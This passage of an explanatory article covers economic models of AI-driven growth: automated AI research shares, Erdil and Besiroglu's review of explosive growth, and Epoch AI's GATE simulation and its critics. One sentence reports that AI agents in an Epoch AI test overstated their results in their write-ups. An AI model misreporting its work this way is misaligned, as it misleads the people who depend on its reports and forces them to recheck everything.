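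The paper also describes how an acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose an AI system depends on two algorithms that each use half of its computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they eliminate that algorithm's use of computing power, the system becomes only twice as efficient. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without getting better at most other work. AI research would then accelerate while the rest of the economy hardly changed, and the links between sectors in Davidson and colleagues' model would no longer hold.

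### How much AI research is automated now

All of these calculations need the current automated share of AI research. The closest thing to a direct figure is an estimate published in September by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided this work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far it was automated.

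This share differs from f because an automated task in the growth models needs no people, whereas Claude leads its share of the work under human supervision. If supervision is essential and cannot be sped up, it remains a weak link however much of the work Claude leads. Weighting by staff time may instead understate f, because a task that machines do entirely takes no staff time and could drop out of the count. The ratings also come from Anthropic's own models, and the company has not published its task list, so outsiders cannot recalculate the share.

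*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a less impressive result from a test by Epoch AI. AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best agent achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain. The agents' write-ups also overstated their results, so people still had to check them.

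The 15 percent measures how good the final result was, not how many of the steps the agents could do, so a low score is compatible with a high f. As a model with weak links predicts, an agent that handles nine tenths of a research project but cannot come up with a good idea may achieve almost nothing. The test also covers only one technique, and success might be easier in parts of AI research where a computer can check each attempt quickly.

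## Epoch's review of the arguments and its GATE simulation

Epoch AI, which ran that test, has also studied what would happen if AI could do most human work, in research and elsewhere. In their 2023 review, written at Epoch and revised in 2024, Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons why world output might then grow by 30 percent a year and nine why it might not.

### Three routes to 30 percent growth

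Their main argument combines automated research with automated production. Suppose machines do all the work, so that output depends only on technology and machines:

Y = A × K^d

If d = 1, doubling the machines doubles output, as in the argument about copying a factory. If land or another fixed input also matters, d is below 1. When people invest in research as well as in machines, growth is hyperbolic if

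r + d > 1

With Bloom and colleagues' r of 0.32 for the American economy, growth accelerates only if d exceeds 0.68. At 0.68, doubling the investment in machines multiplies output by 1.6, and doubling the investment in research eventually multiplies technology by 1.25. Together they double output, which gives steady exponential growth. At d = 1, the same investments multiply output by 2.5, so growth accelerates.

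If natural resources have a weight of 5 percent, d is 0.95, well above the threshold. However, the condition does not determine how soon growth would reach 30 percent. It also assumes that d is constant, but d would fall as output rose if resources were a weak link.

The next argument needs no new technology at all, because investment can buy AI workers. Let s be the share of output that people invest, and c the cost of an AI system that does one person's work. With a weight of 0.7 on labour and 0.3 on other capital, growth eventually exceeds 30 percent a year if

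c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Erdil and Besiroglu base c on an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. Hardware that fast cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, so investing 20 percent of output would be enough. If 30 percent of the machines wore out each year, the required share would be about 40 percent, a level some East Asian countries have reached.

The result is sensitive to c. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which is within the range of estimates, c is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest its entire output. Physical jobs also require robots, and an industrial welding robot costs about $100,000. Adding one to every AI worker would raise the required share from 20 to 83 percent. Chip prices were halving every two and a half years, which would lower the required share, but a rush to build AI workers could raise prices again.

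Finally, rapid automation could produce a burst of growth even if people kept some tasks. The ceiling on research input derived earlier also applies to output. At σ = 0.5, automating 90 percent of tasks can raise output up to 100-fold, and growth would average more than 30 percent a year if the full increase happened within 17 years. At Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the ceiling is 27-fold, and the full increase would have to happen within 12 years for growth to average more than 30 percent.

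Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument. It assumes a nearly unlimited supply of machines, but they estimate that all the computing hardware of the time could have run at most 100 million AI workers. Their values of σ, which come from studies of capital and labour, are also probably too high for tasks.

### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu rate how likely each objection is to block explosive growth. They rate five as "unlikely" to do so: regulation, scarce physical inputs, slow automation, unreliable AI and flawed statistics. They rate four as "very unlikely": harder-to-find ideas, a preference for human work, the record of earlier technologies and the laws of physics.

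Governments could limit large training runs, forbid unsupervised AI in courts and hospitals, or restrict the data that developers use. They could enforce limits on training for a while, because large data centres are easy to find. But better chips and algorithms keep making training cheaper, so enforcement would need more and more surveillance in many countries for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu also expect the economic and military value of AI to undermine cooperation, as happened with nuclear weapons. They cite England, which from the 1780s tried to keep its industrial machines and skilled workers from leaving the country. Smugglers got both out, and England had given up by the 1840s. This is weak evidence about rules on using AI, because England tried to keep the machines from its rivals but let its own factories use them.

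Scarce inputs must stop growth eventually, but Erdil and Besiroglu see room for output to grow roughly 100-fold first, even without any improvement in efficiency. That would take about 18 years at 30 percent a year. The sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and less than 2 percent of habitable land is built up. Factories and equipment also take time to build. China's economy has grown by about 15 percent in its best years, half the rate assumed here, though it was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere.

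The historical record suggests a higher risk that a new obstacle will keep growth from accelerating. Growth accelerated about 30-fold after the beginning of farming, until population growth stopped keeping up. If new obstacles appear at that rate, the chance of meeting one before growth speeds up another tenfold is about 40 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the actual risk is well below this, partly because a rapid switch to AI workers could still produce explosive growth for a time.

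Slow automation would spread the gains over too many years. A 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years, for example, is growth of only 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that studies of AI progress suggest a transition of 30 to 40 years at the slowest. They add that the last tasks matter most. At σ = 0.5, going from 90 to 95 percent automation multiplies the ceiling on output by 4, as much as going from zero to 50 percent. Their reply holds only if machines eventually take over the last tasks, because most of the possible gain is lost if people keep doing them.

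Ideas might also become harder to find than Bloom and colleagues' estimate implies, but with d at 0.95, any r above 0.05 is enough for hyperbolic growth. This would not affect the argument from AI workers, though that argument is only as strong as the estimate of what an AI worker costs.

Unreliable AI would need human supervision, which would add to the tasks that people keep. If people keep a quarter of all tasks and σ is one third, output can rise at most 8-fold, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could block explosive growth. The same calculation applies to work that customers value only when a person does it, such as playing in a chess tournament. For such work, they think 5 to 10 percent of tasks and a σ of 0.7 are more realistic, which would let output rise more than a thousandfold. The ceiling depends heavily on σ, since 10 percent of tasks at a σ of 0.3 gives the 27-fold ceiling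 above.

They deal with the other objections more quickly:

- **Flawed statistics:** Official figures might miss much of the growth. But counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014.
- **Earlier technologies:** Electricity and computers did not speed up growth, but neither of them made labour accumulable.
- **Laws of physics:** In principle, Earth could support the computation for 10^17 virtual workers, so these limits are too distant to matter this century.

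If each of the nine objections had an independent 10 percent chance of blocking explosive growth, there would be a 61 percent chance that at least one would do so. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the true probability is lower than such a calculation gives because the objections are linked. For example, several depend on a low σ, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all human work. They call any probability below 20 percent unreasonably low, but they reject high confidence because the models have never been tested under such conditions.

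### How GATE works

In March 2025 Epoch AI released GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), a simulation of the path to full automation (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu et al., 2025). It starts in 2025 and treats the world as a single economy. An imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, computer chips, research on chips and research on AI software in the way that is best for a typical household over the long run.

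In GATE, spending on chips increases the world's computing power, but buying chips faster makes each one more expensive. The model multiplies this computing power by the efficiency of AI software to get effective compute. Better software increases the effective compute from every chip already in use, whereas better chip designs improve only new chips.

The planner uses part of the effective compute to train AI and part to run it. Training determines which tasks AI can do. Let C be the effective compute that has gone into training, plus a bonus because a trained model can do harder tasks if it runs for longer. The automated share is

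f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(C₁/C₀)

where f₀ is the share at the start, C₀ is the level of C at which the share begins to rise, and C₁ is the level at which AI can do everything. By default f₀ is 10 percent, C₀ is about 10^30.5 operations and C₁ is 10^36.5, so between these levels each tenfold increase in C automates another 15 percent of tasks.

The rest of the effective compute runs AI workers, who replace people completely in the automated tasks. The hardest tasks need a billion times as much computing per worker as the easiest. Human and AI work then combine with ordinary capital to produce output, and the planner invests part of it in the next round. The main default values are:

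| Quantity | Default |
|---|---|
| Largest training run at the start | 5 × 10^25 operations |
| σ between tasks | 0.61 |
| Capital exponent α | 0.35 |
| Weight of natural resources | 0 |
| Chip research | λ = 0.14, β = 0.077 |
| Software research | λ = 0.14, β = 0.32 |
| Greatest possible improvement in chips | 100,000-fold |
| Greatest possible improvement in software | 10,000-fold |
| Share of computing hardware lost each year | 30 percent |

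Some of these values are little more than guesses. The figure for C₁ comes from comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and users can set it from 10^33 to 10^41. The *GATE* paper also gives two different values for each of several defaults, including λ for software and the limit on software improvement.

### What research contributes

Research on chips and software follows the idea production function, with an extra term that slows progress as it approaches the maximum. The research input R is the money spent, not the number of researchers. AI therefore speeds up research only by making the economy richer, which gives the planner more to spend, and the model has no separate step in which AI takes over research. Users who think human researchers will hold progress back can lower λ.

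Measuring R in money also lowers the measured returns to research, because the number of researchers grows less than in proportion to spending. The paper starts from an r of 5.2 for chips and 1.25 for software, measured against the number of researchers, but its defaults imply 1.8 and 0.44 when measured against spending.

GATE holds all other technology constant, so it leaves out the increasing returns of Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument. Its growth comes from AI workers and the one-off gain from automation. It cannot reach a singularity, and growth levels off once machines can do everything. Holding other technology constant was partly a practical choice, since letting it improve would often make growth hyperbolic, and the planner cannot sensibly compare paths with infinite consumption.

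Full automation clearly depends on research on chips and software, though neither the paper nor Epoch AI's later analysis reports how much of the growth comes from that research. Even with the largest bonus for longer running times, training has to grow about 200 million-fold from its starting level. Better chips can multiply it by up to 100,000 and better software by another 10,000. Without these improvements, the planner would have to achieve the whole increase by buying more 2025-level chips.

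### What the simulation predicts

Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), reports growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year while automation is under way. In the default run, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20 percent once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, while growth above 30 percent requires AI that can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

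The speed of automation explains much of this. At the default σ, and with plentiful machines, going from 10 to 30 percent automation raises output by about 51 percent before any new ordinary capital is added. That amounts to growth of 23 percent a year if the step takes two years, but only 2 percent a year if it takes twenty. Jones and Tonetti's slower forecast comes from a lower σ and a much slower pace of automation.

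The default planner also invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. It invests this much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, which makes reaching full automation sooner very valuable. According to the *GATE* paper, major AI companies actually spent about $200 billion on computing in 2024, less than a hundredth of the planner's figure.

Epoch AI tested a more pessimistic version of its GATE simulation with three changes. The planner sees only a tenth of the effect of research spending, believes there is a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks, and cannot move workers out of automated tasks. Growth still reaches 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. The first two changes together reduce initial AI investment from 24 to about 15 percent of output.

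These tests are less demanding than they look, because full automation is always possible in the simulation, given enough computing power, even when the planner doubts it. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin report that even the most pessimistic settings they could enter gave growth of 10 percent in 2030. If the model produces a large acceleration under all available settings, its results provide little evidence that one is likely.

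Potlogea and Ho call 23 percent growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely", and they reject near-certainty in either direction. They conclude that large accelerations happen more easily than they had expected, and that the world may be investing too little in AI. The second lesson is weaker because they cannot explain why real investment is so much lower than in the model. Investors may be too cautious, but they may also know about obstacles that the model leaves out.

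### Reviews and the record so far

Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of 23 percent growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Such growth would require almost every industry in the world to expand at once, including housing, mining and cleaning. GATE makes rapid investment in chips and capital expensive, but it leaves out many other things that slow change, such as clinical trials and political disputes. Benzell and Fradkin also object to using one σ for every pair of tasks, because nobody knows, for example, how well trimming hedges substitutes for driving a bus.

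In one of the reviews Epoch AI requested, the economist Ben Golub praises the model's treatment of chips and software but doubts that σ will stay constant, because an AI system that now does routine work for an expert may later supervise or replace that expert. He also calls some of the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and wants the model to include taxes and subsidies. The paper defends a steep cost of expanding chip production on the grounds that a new chip factory takes about two years to build. It leaves richer links between human and AI work, and markets in place of the planner, to future versions.

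The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *Comments from Ryan*, criticises GATE from the opposite side. Greenblatt argues that the model in effect ignores AI that works faster or better than people, and that even its fast scenario is much slower than what Greenblatt expects. Potlogea and Ho concede that GATE cannot represent software that improves itself rapidly while the rest of the economy changes little. They take criticism from both sides as a reason for moderate confidence. But both criticisms could be right, because GATE's projections could be too fast for factories and too slow for software.

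Epoch AI tells users that the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not its own forecasts. The default path depends on $25 trillion of investment in 2025. Actual investment was far below that, so the model is no basis for expecting 23 percent growth two years later. In early December 2026, Epoch AI's documentation still described a model that starts in 2025 and holds all technology outside computing constant. Epoch AI promises to treat productivity more realistically in future versions.
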